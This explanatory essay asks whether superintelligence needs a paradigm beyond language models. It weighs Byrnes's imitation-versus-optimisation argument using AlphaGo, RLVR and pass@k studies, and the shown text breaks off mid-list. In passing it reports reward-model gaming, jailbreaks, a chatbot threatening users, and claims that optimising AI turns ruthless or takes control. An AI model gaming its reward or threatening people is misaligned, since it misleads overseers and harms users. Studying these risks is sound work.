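# Whether superintelligence needs an AI paradigm beyond language models, and what would give it its power

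## How language models are trained, and what superintelligence means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to be useful. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far outperforms groups of human experts across almost all intellectual work, including the invention of new fields. Researchers disagree about whether language models can lead to superintelligence.

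In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that either a different kind of AI will replace language models and become superintelligent, or developers will change language models until their power has a new source. He says that power now comes almost entirely from imitating people. He thinks a superintelligence would have to run on consequentialist optimisation instead, which means searching for actions that bring about chosen outcomes. To judge this claim, a reader needs to know how language models get their abilities and what would count as superintelligence and as a different kind of AI.

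### Pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random. Training consists of adjusting them.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through a huge body of mostly human-written text. At each position it gives its probabilities, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that really came next. The measure of error, the loss, is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability:

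loss = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token N)]

For the sentence "The kettle is hot", a model might give "kettle" a probability of 0.1 after "The", then give "is" 0.5 and "hot" 0.25. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.46. If the model had given "hot" a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been 1.23. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss. It makes all those changes at once, then moves on to the next batch of text. Over trillions of tokens, this process rewards far more than memorizing phrases, because a model that can do physics will predict the last line of a physics solution better than one that can't.

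A language model's predictions and actions are both tokens, so turning it from a predictor into something that acts takes almost no extra machinery. A program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Byrnes calls this imitative learning, in which an AI learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. He argues that people cannot learn this way, because predicting what someone else will say means predicting incoming sounds, while speaking requires commands to the muscles of the throat, and no mechanical rule converts one into the other.

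### Preferences and checkable rewards

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may well write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, using the same loss as before, and then use reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward.

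One source of reward is human preference. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(score A − score B)), so a two-point lead gives a probability of about 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained hard enough to raise its score will produce answers that score highly but that people would dislike.

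Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) dispenses with the judge and uses an automatic check, such as a test that a program must pass or the correct answer to a mathematics problem. It runs as a loop:

1. The model makes several attempts at a task, often writing out long reasoning before each answer.
2. A checker compares each result with the required one.
3. Successful attempts receive a reward of 1 and failures 0.
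4. The training program changes the weights so that the tokens in successful attempts become more probable and those in failed attempts less so.

If four of sixteen attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so in a common version of the method each success counts for +0.75 in the update and each failure for −0.25. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. RLVR therefore needs problems that a machine can check and that the model can already solve some of the time.

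Pretraining and RLVR are mathematically similar, since both raise or lower log p. In pretraining, the tokens come from people, and every token is treated as correct. In RLVR, the model generates the tokens, so no person needs to have written the successful line of reasoning beforehand, and the tokens' weight in the update depends on how the attempt turned out. Byrnes's argument depends on the fact that RLVR doesn't need a human-written solution, and he uses the term "imitative learning" only for pretraining.

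According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), the training stages after general pretraining have begun within the past year to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. These later stages often consist of artificial RL tasks and carefully chosen data. Byrnes maintains that, despite this shift in computing power, nearly all of the models' ability still comes from pretraining.

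### Weights, context and agents

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends, so every user gets the same weights and no conversation changes them. During use, the model can take in new information only through its context window, the limited stretch of tokens it can read at one time. This includes the user's request, any documents supplied, and whatever the model has written so far. A model can learn a new notation from its context and use it correctly for an hour, but it loses the notation in a new conversation that doesn't include those tokens.

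Developers can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. They can let it write long chains of reasoning before it answers, or have it sample many answers and search among them. They can also connect it to stores of documents and to tools such as a code interpreter. An agent is a language model that uses such tools in a loop. The model writes a command, a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next command, until the job is finished or the budget runs out. An agent can also keep notes in files and read them days later, which gives it a kind of memory, though its weights stay the same.

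### Two standards for superintelligence

Byrnes describes superintelligence through examples of what it could do, without formally defining it. Such an AI could found, staff and grow innovative companies for years without human help, or invent new scientific paradigms on its own. Both examples draw on a comparison with humanity as a whole, which built language, science and industry from nothing, without outside training data. In the discussion under the essay, he turned this comparison into a thought experiment in which millions of AIs are left in a sealed box containing a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they make the kind of scientific and technological progress that people made. He thinks today's language models could not do this.

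Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by their definition, outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, does not qualify because it could only play Go. Millions of copies of a model working together count as a single system. Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence to tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It would reliably do better than the experts, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

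The definition includes a date because human groups become more capable as their tools improve, and a group with good enough tools could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They did not adopt it, partly because it might be much harder to meet. Even the definition they kept can't be tested directly, because nobody can assemble the experts and take away sixteen years of technology. Any verdict would have to rest on indirect evidence.

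A system could meet one of these standards but not the other. Millions of copies of a language model with fixed weights might beat the tens of thousands of experts on any problem people set them, but gradually stop making progress within a few years unless developers kept retraining the model. Such a model would be superintelligent by DeepMind's standard but would fail in the sealed box. Another system might be about as able as one gifted founder or scientist and keep learning from its work for decades. It might build a company or open up a new field, as individual people have, and still achieve far less than a research community of 20,000. Genewein and colleagues would place such a system, if it were broadly expert-level, somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

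The choice of definition affects the whole dispute. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to the step from AGI to superintelligence, even if no single copy rose above human level. On that view, quantity alone might be enough, without a new kind of AI. Byrnes could accept all of this and still ask whether the copies would keep inventing after people stopped supplying them with new knowledge. A critic who relies on DeepMind's standard alone doesn't answer that question. A definition that requires a system both to outperform groups of experts and to invent new fields removes most of the ambiguity, though it leaves open how long the system must carry on without help.

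### What counts as a new paradigm

A paradigm is the basic method by which an AI gets its abilities. It includes what the AI learns from, how it learns, and how it chooses its actions. A language model learns first from human text and then from rewards, through small changes to its weights, and it acts by producing one token after another. MuZero, a DeepMind program for board and video games, instead learned from games it had played, built its own model of how those games unfold, and chose moves by searching ahead through that model.

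Defining a paradigm by its recipe focuses on the process that produces a trained system. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfectly intelligent agent that no computer could run. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure together, rather than with a single trained model.

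The boundary between the current paradigm and a new one is still unclear. Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the current paradigm, which a large community is already working on with the biggest models, from "paradigm shifts", such as completely new architectures or training procedures. That distinction depends partly on which ideas are popular, and other writers classify the same techniques differently. Three cases are especially hard to classify.

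Nearly all of today's language models use the transformer, an architecture in which each token draws directly on all the tokens before it, so computation rises with the square of the text's length. Alternatives such as Mamba carry forward a running summary of fixed size, so their computation rises only in proportion to length. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on training environments for AI agents, lists both new architectures such as Mamba and search at the time of use as paradigm shifts. Genewein and colleagues treat Mamba as an evolution and search at the time of use as part of current practice. By the recipe test, a Mamba model that learns from the same text with the same loss belongs to the same paradigm as the transformer it replaces, because its ability still comes from the same source even if it takes less computation to run.

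A language model trained mostly by RL is harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues count RL after pretraining as part of the current paradigm, and RL in place of pretraining as a possible shift. Developers can change RL's share of training a few percentage points at a time. As that share grows, the model learns less from what people wrote and more from which of its own attempts succeeded. No particular percentage marks the shift, although a model trained almost entirely by RL would have little in common with the systems that Byrnes describes as imitators.

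Whether a language model whose weights change every day is trained in a new way depends on what causes the changes. If developers run the pretraining loss each night over that day's newspapers, they are using the existing training method more often. If the model instead makes lasting changes based on its own experience, the training method needs a new mechanism for selecting which new ideas the model keeps. Genewein and colleagues class such continual learning as an evolution. Byrnes thinks that over long periods this mechanism would have to be consequentialist and would gradually dilute the influence of pretraining. The product might still be called a language model after its abilities had come to depend on something other than pretraining.

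Language models in late 2026 are already very strong. Genewein and colleagues credit them with proving that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and with translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Models have also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, confirmed them and drafted fixes without human help.

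## The argument that superintelligence must rest on consequentialist optimisation

An AI that chose its actions at random would almost never do anything impressive. In the board game Go, a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible games. A random player has no realistic chance of beating a professional. Founding a company or inventing a scientific theory involves far more choices than a game of Go, so an AI needs some way of finding the right actions to succeed at either. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes claims that only two ways work in practice, imitative learning and consequentialist optimisation.

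He presents his case as a conversation with an imaginary optimist. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. An AI that achieves impressive feats must have some way of finding the actions that achieve them. In practice, only imitative learning and consequentialist optimisation can do this.
2. Today's language models rely mainly on imitative learning.
3. Imitative learning cannot take an AI far beyond its human training data.
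4. A superintelligence has to go far beyond those data. It therefore needs consequentialist optimisation, either in a new paradigm or in language models that developers have modified.

Byrnes also claims that consequentialist optimisation makes an AI ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent this. This claim could be false even if the four statements above were all true.

### Where the weight of the argument falls

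The argument gains no support from the premise that any superintelligence would be either a language model or something else. That premise is true by logic alone, as is the statement that any superintelligence would run either on computers in Norway or somewhere else.

Byrnes argues that the first superintelligence will run on consequentialist optimisation whether or not it is a language model. He derives both cases from the claims that ability comes only from imitation or consequentialist optimisation, and that imitation can supply only a limited amount of it. His argument therefore doesn't depend on where the blurred boundary between a heavily modified language model and a new paradigm is drawn.

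The branches depend on someone building a superintelligence. Byrnes expects that to happen because he sees a quadrillion-dollar market for AIs that can keep inventing new sciences and industries, as humanity has. He thinks that if today's models can't do that, researchers will keep working until they build something that can.

Even without the premise that today's language models get most of their ability from imitative learning, the other premises would imply that superintelligence needs consequentialist optimisation. This premise adds that language models have not yet shifted to it. If reinforcement learning already supplied most of their ability, the modified-LLM branch would be well under way, and the behaviour of current models would be better evidence about a future superintelligence. Byrnes defended the premise again in July 2026, in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning,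 not RL*.

If imitation alone can't produce superintelligence, then a superintelligence needs some consequentialist optimisation, but optimisation need not supply most of its power, since an AI could use both sources at once. For that stronger claim, Byrnes relies on his argument that an AI which keeps learning for centuries will gradually lose the influence of its pretraining. A reader who rejects that argument could accept every premise above and still expect a superintelligence to get much of its power from imitation.

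### Which branch Byrnes expects

In a February 2026 essay, Byrnes expected superintelligence to come from a new paradigm rather than from language models, though he wrote that the choice between the two "hardly matters" for his argument. In the comments, he said he was not completely confident in this view of language models.

In *My AGI safety research*, a review dated 4 December, Byrnes (2026) wrote that the main danger he works on has not changed since 2019. He still attributes human intelligence to a large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and considers that algorithm different from language models and more powerful. He copied this part of the review from the 2025 edition with minor updates. In the 2025 edition, he expected that someone would eventually reverse-engineer the algorithm or reinvent something like it, and that AGI and superintelligence would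 follow.

Other safety researchers expect developers to build on language models. *My research agenda and work*, a research plan posted on the Alignment Forum, treats language models with added systems for continuous learning and executive function as the most likely route to an AI capable of taking control of the future, though it accepts that the brain-like AI Byrnes describes could overtake them. A commenter under Byrnes's February essay likewise thought that language models with more reinforcement learning, and perhaps a change to their memory, could probably make progress in the sealed box. These forecasts differ from Byrnes's about what developers will build, but they don't contradict his argument, because added reinforcement learning is one of the modifications he has in mind.

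### Telling the two sources apart

The claim that there are only two sources needs definitions sharp enough to sort difficult cases. An imitative learner estimates p(action | situation) for a skilled person and draws its own action from those probabilities. A consequentialist optimiser favours actions according to how well their outcomes score:

expected score of an action = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome given the action × score of the outcome]

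Suppose one business plan has a 50% chance of earning $10 million and otherwise earns nothing, while another has a 90% chance of earning $4 million and otherwise earns nothing. Their expected earnings are $5 million and $3.6 million, so an optimiser that maximises expected earnings picks the riskier plan. If 80% of skilled managers would choose the safer plan, an imitator of those managers chooses it 80% of the time, regardless of which plan has the higher expected earnings.

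The optimiser doesn't have to calculate the sum. A planning program predicts outcomes before it acts, while a reinforcement learner discovers them by trial and error. Byrnes (2026), in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, puts both in the same class. A practical way to distinguish them from imitators is that only an optimiser would come to act differently if outcomes were scored differently but the human examples stayed the same.

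**A\* search** is an old method for finding the shortest path through a network, such as a road map. For each partial route, it adds the distance covered so far, g, to an estimate of the distance left, h, and it extends the route with the lowest total. If a northern route has covered 3 km with an estimated 6 km left, and a southern route has covered 5 km with an estimated 3 km left, the totals are 9 and 8, so the program extends the southern route. If h never overestimates the distance left, A\* always finds the shortest path. When the distances change, the route changes too, without a human driver to copy, so A\* is a consequentialist optimiser. It is harmless because its outcomes are confined to the map.

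A **base model**, a language model that has only been pretrained, is the clearest case of imitation. It may continue a story in which a general plans a campaign, and the plan may be good. But the general's goals don't make the model an optimiser, because its training includes no score for winning the war.

Natural selection fits only loosely with Byrnes's description of consequentialism as a search for actions that fulfil desires about the future, because it has no desires and can't look ahead. But it does select by results. Organisms that leave more offspring pass on more of their genes, so which traits spread depends on which traits help organisms reproduce. One commenter under the February essay called it consequentialist learning on a terribly slow timescale, yielding at most one bit of information per lifetime. Another pointed out that evolution also registers how many offspring an organism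 has, so if four family sizes were equally likely, each life would yield two bits. Byrnes's own FAQ uses an evolutionary algorithm, a program that breeds and selects other programs, as an example of the same class as reinforcement learning. Natural selection therefore counts as consequentialist optimisation if the definition requires selection by outcomes but not foresight.

**A person who copies an admired friend** is harder to classify. Suppose a teenager learns guitar by copying a friend's playing. This looks like imitation, because the teenager would play differently if the friend did. But hearing a chord doesn't supply the motor commands for playing it, just as hearing a word doesn't supply those for saying it, so the teenager has to try, listen and adjust. The copying also depends on its rewards, and it may stop if the friend's style becomes embarrassing. Byrnes says that human brains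 choose actions purely by reinforcement learning and search. He attributes behaviour like the teenager's to innate drives, including the drive to fit in, that make it rewarding to resemble people one admires.

This classification is consistent, but a system can be in the consequentialist class without going beyond what others already know. Another commenter argued that most advanced human planning consists of methods that people deliberately copy from their culture. Byrnes's definitions concern how a person selects actions, not where their ideas came from, so someone who took nearly every idea from other people could still count as a consequentialist optimiser.

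### Go with and without human games

The two sources can be compared unusually cleanly in Go, because DeepMind built one champion program that started from human games and another that used none. Silver, Huang and colleagues described the first, AlphaGo, in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016).

AlphaGo's training began with imitation. DeepMind trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, raising the log-probability of the move the human had played, much as a language model's pretraining does for the next token. The network learned to predict the human's move 57% of the time. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning rewarded its wins and penalised its losses. After this stage it won more than 80% of games against the network that had only imitated people. DeepMind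 then trained a second network, the value network, on positions from further self-play to estimate which side would win.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a search. The imitation network suggested moves, and the program explored how the game might continue after them. It judged the resulting positions with the value network and with fast simulated games, then made the move it had explored most often. Silver, Huang and colleagues found that the imitation network gave better suggestions than the stronger self-play network. They thought this might be because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

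In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of Go. It had a single network that gave both a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who would win, and it improved through a loop:

1. At each turn the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using p to choose which moves to explore and v to judge the positions it reached.
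2. It recorded how much of the search each move had received, a set of proportions called π, and used them to choose its move.
3. When the game ended, the rules supplied a result z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusted the network so that p came closer to π and v came closer to z.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss was:

loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of [π(move) × log p(move)]

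If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations went through one move, π for that move was 0.75. If the network had given the move a probability p of only 0.3, training raised p. The next search then started from better suggestions and could find still better moves.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The final AlphaGo Zero ratings below are for a larger network trained for 40 days. They use the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points above its opponent is expected to win about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games.

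| Player | Started from human games | Searched during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's imitation network alone | Yes | No | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui in 2015 | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | No | Yes | 5,185 |

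Fan Hui, the European champion, had a rating of 2,908 on this scale, so the pure imitator was far below professional level. The imitator's rating is weak evidence about the limits of imitation, because its network was much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's. DeepMind ran a fairer test by training a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player surpassed it in playing strength within 24 hours of training.

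AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games and used some hand-designed inputs. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 327 points higher, which implies that it should win about 87% of games against Master, and it won 89 out of 100. Training on human games helped Master early on but gave it no lasting advantage.

The second term of AlphaGo Zero's loss has the same form as the pretraining loss. The network learned to predict the moves chosen by its own search, which favoured moves that seemed likely to win, and then used those predictions to play. If DeepMind had reversed the score so that the loser received +1, the same loss would have produced a program that was very good at losing. Whether a system counts as an imitator therefore depends on the source of its training examples, not on the formula. The same test applies to a language model that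 trains on its own best answers, where the result depends on how the best ones were selected.

Go shows that consequentialist optimisation can far exceed human ability without human examples. It is weaker evidence that such optimisation is the only source of superhuman ability. A Go program has a perfect simulator, fixed rules and a clear winner in every game, and it can play millions of games in a few days. Nobody has these advantages when founding a company or developing a new theory, so success in Go doesn't rule out that another method would work better there.

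### Candidates for a third source

When a commenter asked what supported the claim that there were only two sources, Byrnes agreed that conventional programming can also achieve impressive feats. A payroll program, for example, follows steps that a programmer worked out beforehand, without imitating an accountant or searching for good outcomes. Byrnes doesn't think this method can produce superintelligence, which is plausible, since the programmer would first have to understand everything the program was to discover. But the concession narrows the premise he can defend to the claim that only two sources might lead to superintelligence. His argument then rules out one of them, imitation.

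In support of that version, Byrnes said that if another broad approach plausibly led to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is reasonable but limited evidence, because researchers can badly underrate a method they already know, and the method that matters may not have been invented yet. In the 2010s, reinforcement learning and planning had a much larger place in AI research than they did after language models took over. A survey of approaches in 2015 would probably have listed text prediction as a tool for translation and speech recognition, with little hint of what it would become.

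The discussion under the essay produced several more specific candidates, including bootstrapping. A model would think for a long time about a problem, write down its best results and train on them, so that the next round of thinking would start from a higher level. Byrnes objected that the model would also train on its mistakes, become more confident in them and build further mistakes on top. These errors could accumulate quickly. If each new idea has a 99% chance of being right and every idea depends on all the earlier ones, a chain of 100 ideas has a 37% chance of containing no error, and a chain of 1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 23,000.

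AlphaGo Zero trained on its own output millions of times without collapsing, because the rules of Go exposed its mistakes. A language model that trained on its own output would need a similar check. If that check is an experiment, a proof checker or a customer's payment, the model keeps the ideas that lead to good results, which makes the process a form of consequentialist optimisation.

Another candidate was self-checking, in which the model tests new ideas for consistency with each other and with what it already accepts. A check that caught 99% of the errors in the example above would raise the chance of an error-free chain of 1,000 ideas to about 90%. This assumes that the check fails independently of the original reasoning, but a model that makes a mistake because of a false belief will often approve the mistake for the same reason. The model also can't use consistency to choose between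 two theories that are each free of contradiction, such as Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry.

Whether self-checking counts as optimisation or imitation depends on what the check does. If training makes the model more likely to produce ideas that pass, the model is optimising for a score, even though the outcome being scored is inside the model rather than in the world. If the model instead judges ideas as a careful human editor would, having learned this from text, the judgement comes from imitation. A system could also use an imitated judge to supply the score for an optimiser, but that would combine the two known sources and add no new one to Byrnes's list.

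The commenter who proposed self-checking also suggested that an AI might interpret its goals through its existing values, as people do. A doctor who values patients' health might set the narrower goal of shortening waiting times and become very good at pursuing it. If diagnoses became rushed, the doctor would notice the conflict and change course. This is a serious proposal for keeping an AI's behaviour decent, but it doesn't identify a new source of ability. The doctor gets better at shortening waiting times by finding out which changes shorten them, which is consequentialist learning. The doctor's existing values restrict which goals to pursue and which means to accept.

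### Beliefs, actions and surprise

The hardest candidate for Byrnes is learning from surprising observations. People constantly revise their beliefs when something unexpected happens. A chemist who mixes two clear liquids and sees a blue solid appear, for example, learns something without copying anyone or receiving a reward. A commenter argued that such learning isn't imitation, since nobody demonstrates anything, and that it doesn't seem consequentialist enough to be very dangerous.

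Byrnes replied by distinguishing "is" from "ought", or what a person believes from what a person wants or chooses to do. Predictive learning updates beliefs, whereas his two sources were meant to explain the choice of actions. A more accurate prediction doesn't by itself favour one action over another. The chemist now expects a blue solid, but that expectation doesn't determine whether to investigate it, patent it or discard it.

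AlphaGo Zero illustrates his point. Training moved v, its estimate of who would win, toward the results of finished games, so v was a prediction. It affected play only because the search favoured positions with a high v for its own side. A program designed to lose could have used the same estimates and favoured positions with a low v.

One objection is that much intellectual work consists of forming beliefs, so an AI might discover a new theory through prediction alone and leave all the actions to people. Byrnes answers that thinking also involves choices. In one example, a mathematician tries a proof strategy that fails and becomes less likely to try it on similar problems. Byrnes counts this as reinforcement learning, with the choice of what to think about next as the action. He thinks expertise in every field depends on countless small lessons like this. That seems right for any problem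 too large to solve by passively absorbing data, since a thinker who can't examine every possibility has to choose which ones to examine.

The reply therefore shows that learning from surprise is not a third way of choosing actions. But it leaves Byrnes with a weaker claim than his essay made, because showing that a system needs consequentialist optimisation to act doesn't show that its power comes from that optimisation. In the same discussion, he agreed with a commenter that the special ingredient of human intelligence is the cortex and its associated structures, and that the brain's reinforcement learning system isn't especially sophisticated. He insisted only that nobody could leave that system out. So by his own account, the brain's ability to form good models of the world may supply most of its power, while a fairly simple system of rewards directs it.

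His distinction also fits language models less well than people, as he acknowledged. In a language model, the weights that predict facts also produce actions, so training on new facts changes what the model does. Suppose developers kept training a model to predict laboratory instrument readings alongside human text, without scoring it on whether its research succeeded. When continuing a laboratory notebook, it might write what a skilled chemist who knew the new results would do. It would be imitating how people choose actions while using knowledge from measurements that no person had interpreted.

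Such a model would choose actions using only the sources that Byrnes recognises, but its data would no longer be only human, so the claim that imitation can't go far beyond human data wouldn't straightforwardly apply to it. Byrnes could answer that imitation would fail once the model entered a field where no chemist had worked, because it would have no human choices to copy and would have to find out for itself which experiments were worth doing. But some human habits would still help it, such as repeating a surprising experiment or changing one condition at a time, because people developed these habits to study things they didn't yet understand. As long as those habits remained good enough, the model could make discoveries that no person had made while still working the way people do.

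## How much of a language model's ability comes from imitation

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that when one of today's language models writes something that forms part of a skilful plan, 99% of the reason is that "people would write this in similar circumstances", and 1% is everything that happens after pretraining. He expects brain-like AI to replace language models. In that AI, he argues, 99% of the reason would be that the output serves a plan the AI wants to carry out because of its past and present rewards.

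Byrnes bases his case on the fact that a pretrained model writes whatever it has learned to predict. He calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour because the model needs no motive to imitate, whereas people copy others only when they want to.

Byrnes accepts that "imitation" is a loose description. A language model has to generalise from its training text, and it doesn't always do so as a person would. He cites jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and the death threats that an early Bing chatbot made to users. The training text also includes a lot of fiction and raw data, so it isn't a fair sample of how people behave. These caveats concern how closely a model resembles a person, and aren't evidence that its abilities come from rewards.

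### Counting in bits

To explain the 99%, Byrnes imagined asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof and guessed its chance of success after each stage of training. He called the example "somewhat made-up". The contribution of each stage can be measured in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance of success:

bits added = log₂(chance after the stage ÷ chance before it)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits added |
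|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10^−50 | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| After training on preferences | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 95% of the total of 164.4 bits. Byrnes's own figures therefore give slightly less than 99%, though the gap makes little difference to his conclusion. He thinks the later stages favour some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others, rather than developing new ones from scratch.

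A bigger problem is that the percentage depends on where the count starts. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about a 10^−5,000 chance of writing any particular proof of 1,000 tokens. Even if 10^2,000 texts would count as correct, the model's chance of success would be 10^−3,000, and pretraining would supply 99.9% of the bits. Now suppose the count starts from a crude program that writes fluent mathematical English and produces a correct proof once in a billion attempts. Pretraining then adds only 20 bits beyond that program, or 71% of the total, even though reinforcement learning adds the same number of bits in both cases.

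Spelling, grammar, notation and staying on the subject account for most of the 156 bits. Every modern language model has these skills, so they can't explain why one model is useful and another is useless. In Byrnes's example, the improvement from RLVR accounts for a twentieth of the bits but nearly all of the practical value. A mathematician would have to check about 1,000 attempts from the pretrained model to find one correct proof, but only three or four after RLVR.

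The count does reflect how much reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. RLVR needs occasional successes to reinforce, which it gets from a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts but never from one that succeeds once in 10^50. AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random, whereas random text almost never contains a proof.

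But if a model needs both stages to succeed, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Researchers have therefore asked a narrower question that experiments can address: does reinforcement learning let a model find solutions it could not have found before, or does it make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find?

### Many attempts at the same problem

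The usual tool for this question is a score called pass@k. The model makes k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. The score for a whole test is the proportion of problems solved. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 0.1% chance per attempt, a model solves the problem 63% of the time in 1,000 attempts and almost always in 10,000.

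A single attempt measures reliability, while many attempts show whether the model can find a solution at all. If reinforcement learning adds new solutions, the model trained with it should still do better than the pretrained model when both get hundreds of attempts. If it only raises the frequency of solutions the pretrained model can already find, the pretrained model should catch up.

With enough attempts per problem, the pretrained model can outscore the version trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose the pretrained model has a 1% chance per attempt on each of two problems, and reinforcement learning raises the first chance to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt, the average score rises from 1% to 30%. With 256 attempts, where one success is enough to solve a problem, the pretrained model averages 92% and the trained model 50%.

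The measure has weaknesses. Random typing would produce a correct proof given an astronomical number of attempts, so k has to stay within realistic limits. A model can also reach the right numerical answer through faulty reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics tests used openly available pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and both versions of each model had the same settings and no worked examples. The RLVR-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained versions overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science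 and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight pretrained model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The pretrained model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one attempt. In programming, where a solution must pass a full set of tests and guessing is nearly hopeless, the models from before RLVR overtook their RLVR-trained versions in the same way. But the starting models here had been trained further after pretraining, one to follow instructions and the other on a stronger model's reasoning.

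The trade-off also developed over a separate training run, in which the model's success rate on single attempts at its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the proportion it could solve in 256 attempts gradually fell. On AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, the pretrained model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, meaning it was likely to write such answers itself, though this check covered only two problems.

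These results fit Byrnes's description of RLVR well. He cited them in *Foom & Doom 2* but wasn't sure how far to trust the numbers. The main reason for caution is that the models were small and their reinforcement learning was modest by the standards of the leading companies. When Yue and colleagues let the model make 32 attempts per training problem instead of 8, its score over many attempts improved slightly, but the pretrained model still overtook it. They left open whether much more training would change the outcome.

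They also found that one method, distillation, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. It trains a smaller model on reasoning written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, beat its pretrained version however many attempts the two were given. Distillation is a form of imitation, so this result also seems to support Byrnes's view. But DeepSeek-R1 had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, and the experiment can't show whether the new reasoning patterns came from that or from its larger pretraining.

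### Getting the gain without rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favour its own best patterns, the same improvement should be possible without rewards. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α greater than 1 when sampling from a pretrained model. This makes likely answers more dominant. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable.

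Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power differs from doing so one token at a time, as the common technique of lowering the "temperature" does. Suppose a model can open a solution in two ways. Opening A leads to one continuation with a probability of 0.4, and opening B leads to three continuations with a probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling compares 0.4² with 0.6² and picks B 69% of the time. Karan and Du's method squares the probability of each complete answer first, so it compares 0.16 with 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 and picks A 57% of the time. It favours openings that lead to a single likely solution over those that lead to several less likely ones.

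No computer can list every possible answer, so they approximated the result through repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes the first block of an answer.
2. The program picks a random position in the text, and the model rewrites everything after it.
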